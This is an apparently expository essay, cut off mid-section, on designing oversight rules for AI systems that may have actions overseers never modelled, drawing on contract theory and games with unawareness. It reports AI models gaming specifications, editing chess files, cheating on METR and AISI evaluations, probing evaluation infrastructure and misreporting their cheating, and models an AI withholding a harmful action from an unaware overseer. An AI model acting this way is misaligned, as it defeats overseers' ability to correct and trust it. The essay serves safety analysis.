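# Oversight rules for AI systems that may have actions the overseer never modelled

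## Committing to a rule with an incomplete list of actions

An oversight rule for an AI system is a reward, permission or check that an overseer, who may be a person or an organization, sets before the system acts. For example, a company that uses an AI agent to repair software faults decides in advance what counts as success, which files the agent may touch and when a human has to sign off. To choose among rules, the overseer needs some idea of what the agent would do under each one. She relies on her action model, which is the list of actions she believes the AI can take, with their effects. If the AI has an unlisted action, one it can take but she left out, then a rule that was the best possible for the list can get her very little of what she wants.

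In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move, and another, the follower, sees the move and chooses the reply that best serves its own objective, called its best response. Here the overseer is the leader and the AI is the follower. For each rule she could set, the overseer predicts which listed action the AI would choose and what that action would bring her. She then commits to the rule with the best predicted result. She cannot wait to see what the AI does before deciding what to reward.

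Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the steering of a language model as a game of this kind, and one of their examples shows how a leader can gain by anticipating the response. The leader picks a reward model, a function that scores answers. The language model responds with the mix of answers that earns the highest average score, minus a penalty for departing from its original mix. Suppose the model originally gave a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2. If the leader uses those values as the scores, the steered model gives the neutral answer about 23% of the time and the user gets 1.23 on average. If she sets the scores at 0 and 3 instead, the model gives the neutral answer about 69% of the time and the user gets 1.69. The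 whole gain depends on predicting the model's response correctly, which is easy here because there are only two possible answers and the leader knows both. Wang and colleagues also cap the scores, because a model pushed too hard can earn a high reward with inferior or incoherent text.

The set-up treats the AI as a player with its own objective, even though its designers chose that objective. The only conflict of interest this requires is the one Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They write that designer and machine share a goal in principle, but the machine works towards the reward function it actually received. When that function differs from what the humans want, either side's gains by its own measure may come at the other's expense. They call such systems weakly strategic and expect them in routine settings, even without superintelligence.

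### The repair example

The model used below comes from economics. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who hires an agent while knowing only some of the actions the agent can take. Each action has a probability for each level of output and a cost to the agent. The principal announces how much she will pay for each level of output, and the payment can't be negative. The agent knows all of his actions and picks the one with the highest expected payment minus cost, breaking ties in the principal's favor. The principal sees the output but not the action, and she keeps the output minus the payment.

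An overseer wants a machine repaired. A working repair is worth 100 to her and a failed one is worth nothing. Her list gives the AI two possible actions. It can do nothing, at no cost, or make an honest repair, which costs it 20 and works with probability 0.8. She considers paying the AI a fixed share of the output. An honest repair produces 80 on average, so a quarter share pays the AI 20 on average, exactly its cost. The AI is then indifferent between the two actions. Assuming it breaks ties in her favour, it makes the repair and she keeps 60 on average.

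If the AI can take only the actions on her list, no other payment rule leaves her better off than this share. With a smaller share, the AI would lose by repairing and would do nothing, and a larger share would pay it more than necessary. A more complex payment schedule can't help either, because the honest repair creates 80 of value at a cost of 20, and she already keeps the entire difference of 60.

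Now add one action that she left out, a free patch that costs the AI nothing and works with probability 0.1.

| Action | Chance of working | Cost to the AI | AI's expected payoff | Overseer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest repair | 0.8 | 20 | 20 − 20 = 0 | 60 |
| Free patch (unlisted) | 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The AI earns 2.5 from the patch and nothing from the honest repair, so it patches. The overseer expected 60 and gets 7.5.

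The way she chose the share contributed more to the size of the loss than the patch did. She paid the AI as little as would still get the honest repair, so it had no reason to prefer that repair over anything that paid even slightly more. It would have chosen a free patch with any chance of working, and her payoff, 75 times that chance, goes to zero as the patch gets worse. A larger share would have left some margin, but it would have reduced her payoff even if no patch existed.

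Unlisted actions can also benefit the overseer. Suppose the AI had instead found a better repair that works with probability 0.9 and costs 10. Under the same quarter share, the AI would earn 12.5 and the overseer would get 67.5, more than she had planned on. An unlisted action hurts her when it earns the AI more and her less, which is possible in this example because the action is cheap.

Carroll allows the cost of an action to be money or the unpleasantness of effort. For an AI, cost is whatever makes the system disfavour an action, such as a charge for computing time, a deduction for every extra step, or, in the model of Wang and colleagues, a penalty for straying from its earlier answers. The figure of 20 is therefore a claim about the AI's objective, and an overseer could get it wrong even with a complete list of actions.

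### Three mistakes behind the same bad rule

An overseer who offers a quarter share to an AI that has the patch may have made any of three mistakes. The mistakes can lead to the same rule and the same loss, but they need different remedies.

The overseer may never have thought of the patch. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, calls this unawareness and defines it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. He compares it with the more familiar conditions of risk and ambiguity. Under risk, a person can list everything relevant and assign probabilities to it. Under ambiguity, she can still make the list but has trouble assigning the probabilities. Under unawareness, the list is incomplete. An overseer who is unaware of the patch assigns it no probability, not even zero, because she has not conceived of it.

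Or she may have thought of the patch but believed it impossible, perhaps because she trusted the acceptance test to reject patches or supposed that the AI had no access to the part it would need. She then gives the patch a probability of zero, so her calculation has the same result as if she had never thought of it.

Or she knew that the patch was possible but thought it unlikely. If she puts the chance that the AI has it at one in fifty, the quarter share is worth 58.95 to her on average instead of 60, and she may sensibly decide not to guard against a difference of 1.05. If the true chance is one in two, the share is worth only 33.75 on average, and she decided badly because her estimate was wrong, even though her arithmetic was correct.

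Li (2008), in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability*, argues that being unaware of an event differs from assigning it zero probability, although people often treat the two as the same because neither an unthought-of event nor an impossible one affects a rational person's plans. To assign an event zero probability, a person has to be aware of it. Someone unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation, whereas nobody can coherently give zero probability to both. An overseer who thinks the patch impossible would happily bet that the AI will not use it, but one who has never conceived of the patch could not understand the bet. Schipper (2009) turns this asymmetry into a criterion by which a person is unaware of an event exactly when her choices treat both the event and its negation as "null", meaning that what she would receive in either case makes no difference to what she chooses.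 Li notes that this is awkward to use as a practical test, because asking someone to rank bets on an event makes her aware of it.

Li also finds that learning of a possibility one was unaware of can change the relative odds of the others. Suppose an urn holds black, white and red balls, each colour equally likely, and a man is unaware of the red ones. His probability for black could be anywhere from one third to two thirds, depending on whether he has been mistaking red balls for white or for black. When he learns about red, the odds between black and white may therefore shift. If he had known about red but given it zero probability, revising in the standard way would leave those odds unchanged. The same shift can happen in the repair example. If the overseer based her figure of 0.8 on past jobs, and some of those jobs were patches that she counted as honest repairs, learning about the patch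 undermines the 0.8 too. She then has to recheck the existing entries on her list as well as add the patch.

An overseer can correct a false belief that something blocks the patch by testing the barrier, and can correct a misjudged probability with data. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) shows how data can help when the list is complete. The principal knows how the world behaves but not how the agent believes it behaves. She starts with a finite set of models that the agent might hold, learns about the agent's model by Bayesian updating, and computes the cheapest payments that would work given her estimate. Such updating shifts belief among the entries on a list but cannot by itself add one, so it doesn't help an overseer whose list never included the patch.

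The overseer may still suspect that her list has gaps. Schipper points out that a person can know there may be things she is unaware of, although she can never know that she is unaware of a particular thing. Li gives the example of insurance companies in the 1970s, which did not know that lead-based paint harms the body but could well have known that they were missing something. An overseer has a reason to look for protective rules only if she has this awareness of unawareness. (Standard game trees cannot represent it, because in them every player is aware of every action. Games with unawareness replace the single tree with a collection of trees.) Awareness of unawareness also makes commitment less attractive. Li argues that someone who expects to become aware of more tomorrow would rather wait until then to make tomorrow's decision. An overseer who must fix a rule today gives up some of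 that freedom, and she cannot know in advance how much it would have been worth.

A gap in a rule does not prove that the overseer failed to think of something. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who compare reward functions to contracts that fail to cover every case, list several sources of such gaps. Only one involves unawareness, where designers sometimes fail to think of a contingency and perhaps could not have thought of it. Designers also stop specifying because further work would cost too much, leave out a condition because no known technique can build it into a reward, or put off a decision until they know more.

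### Specification gaming and conservative defaults

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition of specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. An everyday example is a student who copies a classmate's homework to get a good mark. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses a version that is easier to apply in experiments, in which an action counts if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation function. The free patch is an example of specification gaming because the overseer wanted a working machine, but the stated objective was a share of output minus cost, and the patch does better on that objective while usually leaving the machine broken. Specification gaming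 overlaps with taking an unlisted action, but they are not the same. The student's teacher already knows that copying is possible, and the better repair with probability 0.9 was unlisted but did not game the objective.

A conservative default sets what the AI does in cases the rule does not cover, and is chosen to limit harm. The AI might refuse to act, ask the overseer, or do what a trusted policy would have done. If the overseer in the repair example could enforce a default of "do nothing except the listed repair", the AI would lose the patch, the tie would again be broken in her favour, and she would get 60. But she would also lose the better repair and the 67.5 that came with it. Applying the default also requires somebody to recognise, before the harm is done, that the AI is about to take an action the rule does not cover. The payment rule did not require this; Carroll's principal sees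 only output.

### Why capability widens the gap

The overseer's list changes only when somebody revises it, while the AI's real set of actions grows with every tool or skill it acquires. This set grows faster than the number of tools. Going from ten tools to twenty, for example, raises the number of possible five-step sequences from 100,000 to 3.2 million. Most of those sequences are useless, but the AI needs only one that gives it more reward than the action the overseer had in mind, and a more capable system is better at finding it. Extra actions can only make the agent better off, as Carroll notes, but they can leave the overseer worse off.

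Experiments support part of this argument. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one task is empty, and an automatic test checks only the answer's format. The model games this setting if it invents an answer without mentioning the missing description. They compared four open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and the rate of gaming rose in all four, by between 32% and 170%. Some of the weaker models never got far enough in the complicated settings to be able to game them. Letting a model reason for longer had a smaller effect. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more at high effort, but the error bars overlap for three of them, and every model gamed less with more reasoning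 in at least one setting.

These results are better evidence of models' willingness to take unintended actions than of their ability to discover them. The experimenters planted the loopholes themselves, so the actions were on their own list, and they deliberately favoured loopholes that take little skill so that they could compare weak models with strong ones. The study shows that reasoning training makes models more likely to take an unintended action within their reach. It does not measure how many actions that nobody planted come within reach, and the case here relies on the counting argument for that.

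The overseer may not be able to rely on the AI to tell her which actions she has missed. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a similar problem in which a buyer is unaware of some of the cost levels a contractor might have. When the missing levels are all high, contractors with those costs disclose them, because otherwise no contract on offer would suit them. When the missing levels are all low, no contractor discloses anything and the buyer remains unaware. This result applies to the AI only by analogy, since the contractor conceals his costs and the AI would conceal an action it can take. But the incentive looks much the same, because an AI under the quarter share earns 2.5 as long as the overseer doesn't know about the free patch, and nothing once she learns of it and blocks it.

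## How game theory represents an action one player has not thought of

An ordinary game tree is a diagram of who can move when and the payoffs from each sequence of moves. It cannot show that the overseer in the repair example has two actions in mind while the AI has three. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, quotes the economist Shackle's 1972 complaint that game theory rules out surprise from the start, since its players know "everything that can happen".

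Game theory has a standard method for modelling players who lack information. In 1967 John Harsanyi showed how to convert a game in which players are unsure of something, such as one another's payoffs, into a game that opens with a chance move by "nature". Nature selects the payoffs, and each player sees only part of the result. In the repair example, nature could decide whether the AI has the free patch, and the overseer could put the chance at one in fifty. She can do this only if her game tree includes the patch. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, point out that all such methods require players to be aware of every possible move. Their counterexamples include companies that rely on customers not knowing they can complain, and armies with a technology the enemy has never conceived of.

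### Why deleting the action is not enough

A player who has not thought of an action can't choose it, but removing the action from the game tree is not enough to represent this. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows why with an example in which two friends each choose a concert. If both hear Bach, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If both hear Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they split up they get nothing. He would most like to hear Mozart at a concert out of town, which would give her 2 if she went too, but he can get there only if she lends him her car. If she keeps the car, he can reason that she gave up a payoff of 2 and so must be going to Bach, where she could get 3, so he goes to Bach too.

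If the Mozart concert is in town but he has never heard of it, she can choose whether to tell him. If she says nothing, he again has only Bach and Stravinsky to choose from. But he can't draw the same inference, because he doesn't know there was anything to tell, so either concert is a reasonable choice for him. A game tree without the Mozart concert would represent both situations in the same way.

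Keeping the possibility on the tree with probability zero also gives wrong predictions. In another of their examples, an expert sees whether the world is in state 0 or state 1 and then recommends policy 0 or policy 1 to a decision maker. A mismatch between policy and state lowers each player's payoff by 1, and a false recommendation lowers the expert's payoff by a further 10. The decision maker expects state 0, but the expert recommends policy 1. If she had considered state 1 and given it zero probability, she could explain the recommendation only by concluding that state 1 had occurred, so she would follow it. If she has never conceived of state 1, she may conclude that the expert acted irrationally and stay with policy 0, or she may invent another explanation, perhaps that the expert's interests are opposed to hers, and reject the advice for that reason.

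An alarm with no explanation of what set it off could correct an overseer who had thought of the free patch and dismissed it as impossible, but it may do nothing for one who has never thought of patches.

### Building a game with unaware players

Halpern and Rêgo start from an ordinary game tree, which they call the underlying game. In their example, player A moves first and can go down, which ends the game with 1 for each player, or across. If A goes across, B can also go across, which gives A 0 and B 2, or go down, which gives A 2 and B 3. When both players know the tree, A can go across and rely on B to go down. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. If A doesn't know that B can go down, however, A expects to get 0 from going across and so goes down. A would go across if A knew that B would go down, but A cannot contemplate that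 move, so the usual equilibrium gives the wrong prediction.

An augmented game adds a record of awareness to the underlying game. At every point where a player moves, it lists the sequences of moves in the underlying game that the player is aware of. Awareness can grow during play, as when B learns from A's move across that going down is possible, but it cannot shrink. A player's awareness must be the same at any two points the player can't tell apart. An augmented game may also include chance moves that determine who is aware of what.

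Players may disagree about which game they are in, so a "game with awareness" is a set of augmented games. One is the modeller's game, which contains every real move and describes what actually happens. The others are views that some player holds, or that some player thinks another might hold. A function links the games. It takes a game and a point in it, and returns the game that the player moving there believes to be the true one, along with the points in that game where she thinks she might be. Applying the function repeatedly gives what one player thinks another thinks, and so on. Consistency conditions keep these views coherent. For example, a player can't believe that anyone else is aware of a move that she is unaware of herself.

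Halpern and Rêgo illustrate this with a case in which both players know the whole game tree, but A believes with probability *p* that B is unaware of the move down. They need three games to represent it. The modeller's game is the original tree. A's game opens with a chance move that makes B unaware with probability *p*. The third is the game an unaware B would think they were playing, in which B has no move down and neither player has thought of one.

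In an ordinary game, a strategy is a complete plan for every situation that might arise. A player cannot plan for becoming aware of something she has not conceived of, so Halpern and Rêgo replace the single plan with a set of local strategies, one for each game the player might believe she is in. In effect, they treat one person with two different views of the game as two players, because she cannot revise her earlier moves once she learns of a new one, and while she held the old view she never considered that it might change.

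In a generalized Nash equilibrium, each local strategy is a best response to the other players' local strategies in the game its owner believes is being played. In the example, A expects 2(1 − *p*) from going across and 1 from going down. If *p* is below one half, there is an equilibrium in which A goes across, and A gets 2 and the other player gets 3. If *p* is above one half, A goes down and each player gets 1, even though both know about the move that would have made them better off.

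Another equilibrium exists for every value of *p*. B plans to go across even when aware of the better move, so A goes down and B never has to carry out the plan. Ordinary Nash equilibrium has the same weakness. According to Schipper's 2014 survey, Rêgo and Halpern later extended sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept, to these games.

### The deploy-or-hold game

The same method applies to an overseer deciding whether to deploy an AI or hold it back. Once deployed, the AI can comply or take another action, which the overseer may not have thought of.

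| What happens | Overseer's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 1 | 1 |
| Deploy, and the AI complies | 3 | 1 |
| Deploy, and the AI takes the unlisted action | −5 | 2 |

An unaware overseer believes she is playing a smaller game that has only the first two rows. In that game, deploying gives her 3 and holding gives her 1, so she deploys, which is the correct choice given her beliefs. The AI she imagines complies because it has no other move. The real AI believes it is playing the full game and takes the unlisted action, which gives it 2 instead of 1. These three local strategies are the only generalized Nash equilibrium, and they give the overseer −5 in the modeller's game.

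An overseer who is aware of the action, and knows that the AI is too, expects a payoff of −5 from deploying, so she holds. Awareness raises her payoff by 6. She is still worse off than if the action didn't exist, because she could then deploy safely for a payoff of 3.

She might also know of the action without knowing whether the AI has discovered it. If *q* is her probability that it has, her expected payoff from deploying is 3(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, or 3 − 8*q*. Deploying is better than holding when *q* is below one quarter. If *q* is one in ten, she expects 2.2 and deploys. A more capable AI is more likely to have found the action, so deploying can become a bad decision even if her list and the payoffs stay the same.

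This version assumes that players take only actions they are aware of. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) builds that assumption into its definition of a strategy, on the grounds that the theory is a benchmark for rational play. The assumption is a better fit for an AI that plans ahead than for one still learning by trial and error, which can stumble on an action it had not represented beforehand.

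Halpern and Rêgo prove that every game with awareness has a generalized Nash equilibrium. Their proof combines all the games in the set into one large ordinary game, which opens with a chance move that picks one of the original games, each with positive probability. Every pair of a player and a game that player believes in becomes a separate player in the large game. For deploy-or-hold, this gives three players: the overseer who believes in the small game, the AI she imagines, and the real AI. Each receives the usual payoff if chance picks the game that player believes in, and zero otherwise.

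Suppose chance picks the full game or the small one with equal probability. The overseer can't tell which game she is in, but her choice affects her payoff only in the small one, where deploying earns her 3 and holding earns her 1. Halving both payoffs does not change which is larger, so she deploys. Similarly, the real AI compares half of 2 with half of 1 and takes the unlisted action. Any other positive probabilities would produce the same choices. The Nash equilibria of the glued game therefore match the generalized equilibria of the original one. In other games, Halpern and Rêgo first have to remove any move that a player is unaware of when she would make it. The glued game may have infinitely many players, but it is guaranteed an equilibrium because each player has finitely many decisions and a payoff that depends on finitely many other players.

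The glued game is a device for the proof and does not describe anyone's beliefs. An ordinary player in the overseer's position would consider both the full game and the small game possible, whereas the unaware overseer considers only the small one possible. Because of the zero payoffs, this difference does not matter for finding equilibria. Heifetz and colleagues explain why an opening move by nature cannot in general replace a model of unawareness. In an ordinary game, the points a player considers possible are exactly the points at which she has that state of mind. Here the overseer is at the start of the full game but considers only the start of the small game possible. She also has no prior belief about the full game to update by Bayes' rule when the unlisted action surprises her.

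### When the AI knows that the overseer is unaware

In deploy-or-hold as it stands, the AI's beliefs about the overseer don't affect its choice, because it moves last and prefers a payoff of 2 to a payoff of 1 whether she deployed out of ignorance or by mistake. Its beliefs about her matter once it can act before she decides.

Suppose the AI can mention the unlisted action beforehand, and that if it does, the overseer understands the action and holds. Suppose also that the AI has a slight preference for candour, which adds 0.1 to its payoff when it mentions the action.

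| The AI believes the overseer is | AI expects from silence | AI expects from mentioning the action | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware | 2 | 1.1 | Silence |
| Aware | 1 | 1.1 | Mention it |

An AI that thinks the overseer already knows about the action expects her to hold whether or not it tells her, so it loses nothing by telling her. If it puts the probability that she is unaware at *r*, its expected payoff from silence is 1 + *r*, and it stays silent whenever *r* is above 0.1. An unaware overseer therefore gets −5 from an AI that correctly judges her to be unaware and 1 from an AI that wrongly thinks she is aware. An aware overseer gets 1 from either AI, because she holds regardless of what it tells her.

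An overseer who knows that the AI might be withholding something can treat its silence as a bad sign. An unaware overseer, like the friend who has never heard of the Mozart concert, can infer nothing from that silence. Heifetz and colleagues report a related result about verifiable disclosure. In a model by Milgrom and Roberts, all the information is disclosed if the players reason cautiously, but this need not happen when the receiver is unaware of one of the dimensions the information concerns.

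Competition between informed parties sometimes makes up for what another player has not thought of. Heifetz and colleagues describe work by Schipper and Woo on elections, in which rival candidates who target individual voters produce the same outcomes as if the voters had been aware of every issue. But in his survey, Schipper describes a model by Li and colleagues with the opposite result. Two firms sell products with a possible adverse effect that consumers have not thought of, and both may keep quiet because mentioning it would shrink the market for both. An overseer who hopes that a second AI will report what the first one can do should therefore ask whether the report would also disadvantage the second AI. If both AIs have the same action that the overseer has not thought of, and reporting it would stop both from using it, they are in the same position as the two firms.

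### Ordered trees and rationalizability

Heifetz and colleagues build their games more simply. They begin with a single tree of physical moves and add smaller trees made by cutting branches off it. The trees are partially ordered. One tree ranks below another if all its points also appear in the other, and two trees are unranked if each has points the other lacks. In ordinary game theory, an information set is the collection of points that a player can't tell apart. Heifetz and colleagues let the information set for a point in one tree lie in a smaller tree. At the start of the full deploy-or-hold tree, the overseer's information set is the start of the small tree, and this one link represents both what she knows and what she is unaware of.

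Halpern and Rêgo represent information and awareness separately, with ordinary information sets in each game and another function for awareness. As a result, a player's information set can contain a sequence of moves that she has never thought of. They interpret the set as the points at which she has received the same signals, not as the points she considers possible. In his survey, Schipper objects to this kind of hidden knowledge, comparing it to Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity while being unaware of it. The objection concerns interpretation, and the two methods predict the same behaviour for deploy-or-hold.

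The larger disagreement is about how to solve the games. Heifetz and colleagues use extensive-form rationalizability instead of equilibrium. This method eliminates strategies in rounds, but some always survive. In the first round, a strategy survives if, at each decision it leads to, it is the best choice under some belief about what the others do. In each later round, players may believe only in strategies of the others that survived the previous round, provided at least one of those could have led to the current point. If none could, the player falls back on the most rational explanation available. A player who becomes aware of something because of another player's move therefore looks for a purpose behind that move before concluding that it was a mistake.

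If the overseer is unaware of the unlisted action, deploy-or-hold is solved in one round of elimination. Deploying is the only sensible choice on her tree, and the unlisted action is the AI's only sensible choice on the full tree. If she is aware of it, the game takes two rounds. In the first, deploying survives because she can still believe that the AI will comply, but compliance itself is eliminated. In the second, she must expect the unlisted action, so she holds. This reasoning does not assume that the players already know one another's strategies. It also rules out the odd equilibrium in Halpern and Rêgo's example, because an aware B who has the move gets 3 from going down and only 2 from going across.

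In *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (2011, last revised April 2026), Schipper carries out this elimination with payoff tables, one for each tree. He eliminates a strategy if some alternative, possibly a random mixture, does better against everything the other players might still do, given that play has reached a particular information set. He proves that the strategies left after each round are the same ones that rationalizability leaves. The new feature under unawareness is that an elimination in a smaller table carries over to the larger ones. If a choice is bad in the game that a player believes in, better informed players can rule out every full strategy that contains it, even when it would be a good choice for someone who knew what they know.

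In one version of deploy-or-hold, the AI can speak first and knows that the overseer is unaware of the action. Her full strategy specifies what she does if the AI mentions the action and what she does if it stays silent. In the small table, holding gives her 1 and deploying gives her 3, so the first round eliminates holding. Because she is unaware of the action, the AI can then rule out every full strategy in which she holds after silence, even though holding would protect her in the full table. The second round eliminates deploying after the AI has mentioned the action. The AI can now predict what she will do in either case, so in the third round it compares its payoff of 2 from silence with 1.1 from mentioning the action, and stays silent.

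In the concert example, unawareness left more outcomes open than the lack of a car did, but in Schipper's own example it leaves fewer open than unavailability does. Rowena decides whether to tell Colin about an action M, and then both choose at the same time. When M is unavailable to Colin, he knows that Rowena can still play it, and either of his remaining actions, B or S, may be sensible. When he is unaware of M, he doesn't consider that Rowena might play it. S is then worse than B whatever he expects her to do, so he plays B. Rowena keeps quiet and plays M herself. Schipper concludes that neither unawareness nor unavailability gives sharper predictions in general.

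He also finds that the tables are not sufficient by themselves. For ordinary games, there is a long-standing argument that the payoff table contains everything strategically relevant. Under unawareness, the analyst must also keep track of the information sets, because they determine which strategies a player can think of at each point. (He gives parallel results for prudent rationalizability, a more cautious version of the same procedure.)

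### What equilibrium means when a surprise is coming

Game theorists usually justify Nash equilibrium by supposing either that the players agreed on how to behave or that they learned it by playing repeatedly until nobody had a reason to change. Heifetz and colleagues find neither justification convincing when a player is about to become aware of something, because the surprise overturns her view of the game and there is no reason to think a new convention is already in place. Schipper similarly argues in his survey that players can't have learned how others use an action they have never encountered.

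In his 2021 paper, Schipper develops this with an example very close to deploy-or-hold. A principal can do some work herself or delegate it to an agent who has three possible actions, two of which she knows about. Delegating looks better to her whichever of the two she expects. The agent then takes the third action, which gives him 10 and her nothing. Schipper made the example simple enough that every solution concept in the literature predicts this behaviour, but he does not call it an equilibrium, because the principal now knows about the third action and will do the work herself next time. He calls such games "self-destroying" because rational play destroys one player's view of the game.

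The deploy-or-hold outcome of −5 is a generalized Nash equilibrium only in the sense that each side responds optimally within its own view. It predicts what will happen the first time the two play. If the overseer can see afterwards what the AI did, there is no reason to expect the same result again. The first-play prediction may still be the one that matters for an oversight rule, because some losses are too large to accept even once.

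Schipper uses the word "equilibrium" only for cases in which play reveals nothing new, and he calls these equilibria self-confirming. The aware overseer who holds is in such an equilibrium, but an unaware player can be in one too. If compliance were worth only 0.5 to the overseer instead of 3, she would hold even without knowing of the unlisted action. She would then never see the AI take it, and her list would stay incomplete. If compliance later became more valuable, she would deploy while still unaware of the action, and a long record without surprises would not have warned her of it.

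### Applications to AI

In his 2026 revision, Schipper lists applications in contract theory, mechanism design, disclosure, elections and financial markets, but none in AI. One of these applications is Francetich and Schipper's screening model, in which low-cost contractors kept quiet for much the same reason as the AI in the table above.

In *A Logic of Inability*, Wang (2026) studies a related idea with AI safety in mind. Wang starts by observing that a containment mechanism is trustworthy only if the system inside is unable to get around it, which is a stronger condition than being disposed not to. In this logic, a group of agents is unable to ensure an outcome if, for every joint action the group has, the remaining agents have some reply that prevents that outcome. The definition covers a single round of simultaneous moves, and Wang presents it as a starting point for richer versions.

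A proof that an AI is unable to bring about an outcome holds only for the set of actions it assumes. In the small deploy-or-hold game, a deployed AI can only comply, so it cannot bring about the outcome in which the overseer loses 5, but in the full game it can. An overseer could therefore validly prove inability from her own list of actions and still lose 5. Wang's framework assumes the same set of actions for everybody, so it cannot represent a difference between the overseer's set and the real one. Games with unawareness can represent this difference, but they don't produce proofs of containment.

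Halpern and Rêgo also suggest a computational reading of awareness that suits AI agents. Chess players know every legal move but are not aware of all the consequences of those moves. Likewise, an overseer may know every command that a software agent can run but be unaware of what some sequence of commands would achieve, so a complete list of permissions can still leave large gaps in the overseer's model of the agent's actions.

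All these models require somebody who already knows the unlisted action to write down the full tree. Halpern and Rêgo describe their modeller as omniscient. The models can therefore help explain a failure afterwards, or help a designer predict how a rule would work for an overseer who knows less than he does. An unaware overseer can't use them to find out what is missing from her own list, because she would already need to know the missing action to draw the full tree. If she only suspects a gap, she needs a way to put a move she can't describe on the tree. Halpern and Rêgo represent such moves with what they call virtual moves.

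## What AI systems have done that their designers did not plan for

An overseer may fail to prevent an unplanned action because she was unaware that it was possible, believed that something blocked it, or thought it unlikely. Her mistake cannot be identified from the damage alone. Identifying it requires evidence of what she believed beforehand, such as a barrier against the action, an instruction forbidding it, or a warning she dismissed. In 2026 several organizations published accounts of AI incidents that contain some of this evidence.

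### Three routes to an unearned reward

Most early cases came from games and simulations. In 2017, Popov and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm the task of stacking a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues used this as an example of specification gaming in a 2020 post for DeepMind. They pointed out that a researcher developing learning algorithms may welcome such behaviour, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve the stated objective, but that it is a problem for someone who wants the blocks stacked.

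An AI can collect an unearned reward in three ways. It can take a listed action that the overseer scores too highly, as when a teacher gives copied homework full marks. It can take an unlisted action, like the free patch. It can also interfere with the scoring itself, for example by tampering with the gauge that shows the overseer whether the machine is running. The overseer may or may not have listed tampering, so the third way overlaps with the other two. Tampering also damages her evidence about what the AI did.

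In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research had language models play chess against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than they were. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes the results. In a substantial fraction of trials, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 edited the game's files instead of losing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

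Changing the position on the board affects the scoring, because the position determines who wins. The experiment is not evidence for any of the three mistakes, since the researchers set out to demonstrate specification gaming and so already had it in mind. But the hint told the older models that playing properly would fail without giving them any new abilities, so they must already have been able to attempt the workarounds. An overseer who had tested those models without the hint might have concluded that they were incapable of the action, when they had only lacked a reason to look for it.

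### Cheating in capability tests

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into a similar problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how one scores these attempts:

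| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

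METR's standard method applies a conservative default to cheating as a whole, so METR had to detect each trick but did not have to foresee it in order to mark it as a failure. The default can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets no credit. An overseer can expect a kind of action without knowing what form it will take. METR had clearly thought of cheating, but it is unclear from its post whether anyone there had thought of these two tricks.

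In cybersecurity tests run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a model has to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by hacking a simulated system within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat some of the time. The tests covered five models with 475 runs each, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, or about 67, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

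Some of these actions broke explicit rules, so AISI had listed them. It had also successfully guarded against some of them, so an overseer who thinks an action is blocked is sometimes right. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off an alert, and the attempt failed because the infrastructure was secure.

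Asking the models afterwards was a poor way to find out what they had done. They did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some of this may be genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. In each task, an agent is given a target program and the vulnerability it must exploit, and it proves success by retrieving a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents, each in an environment that OpenAI believed was cut off from the internet and from the other agents.

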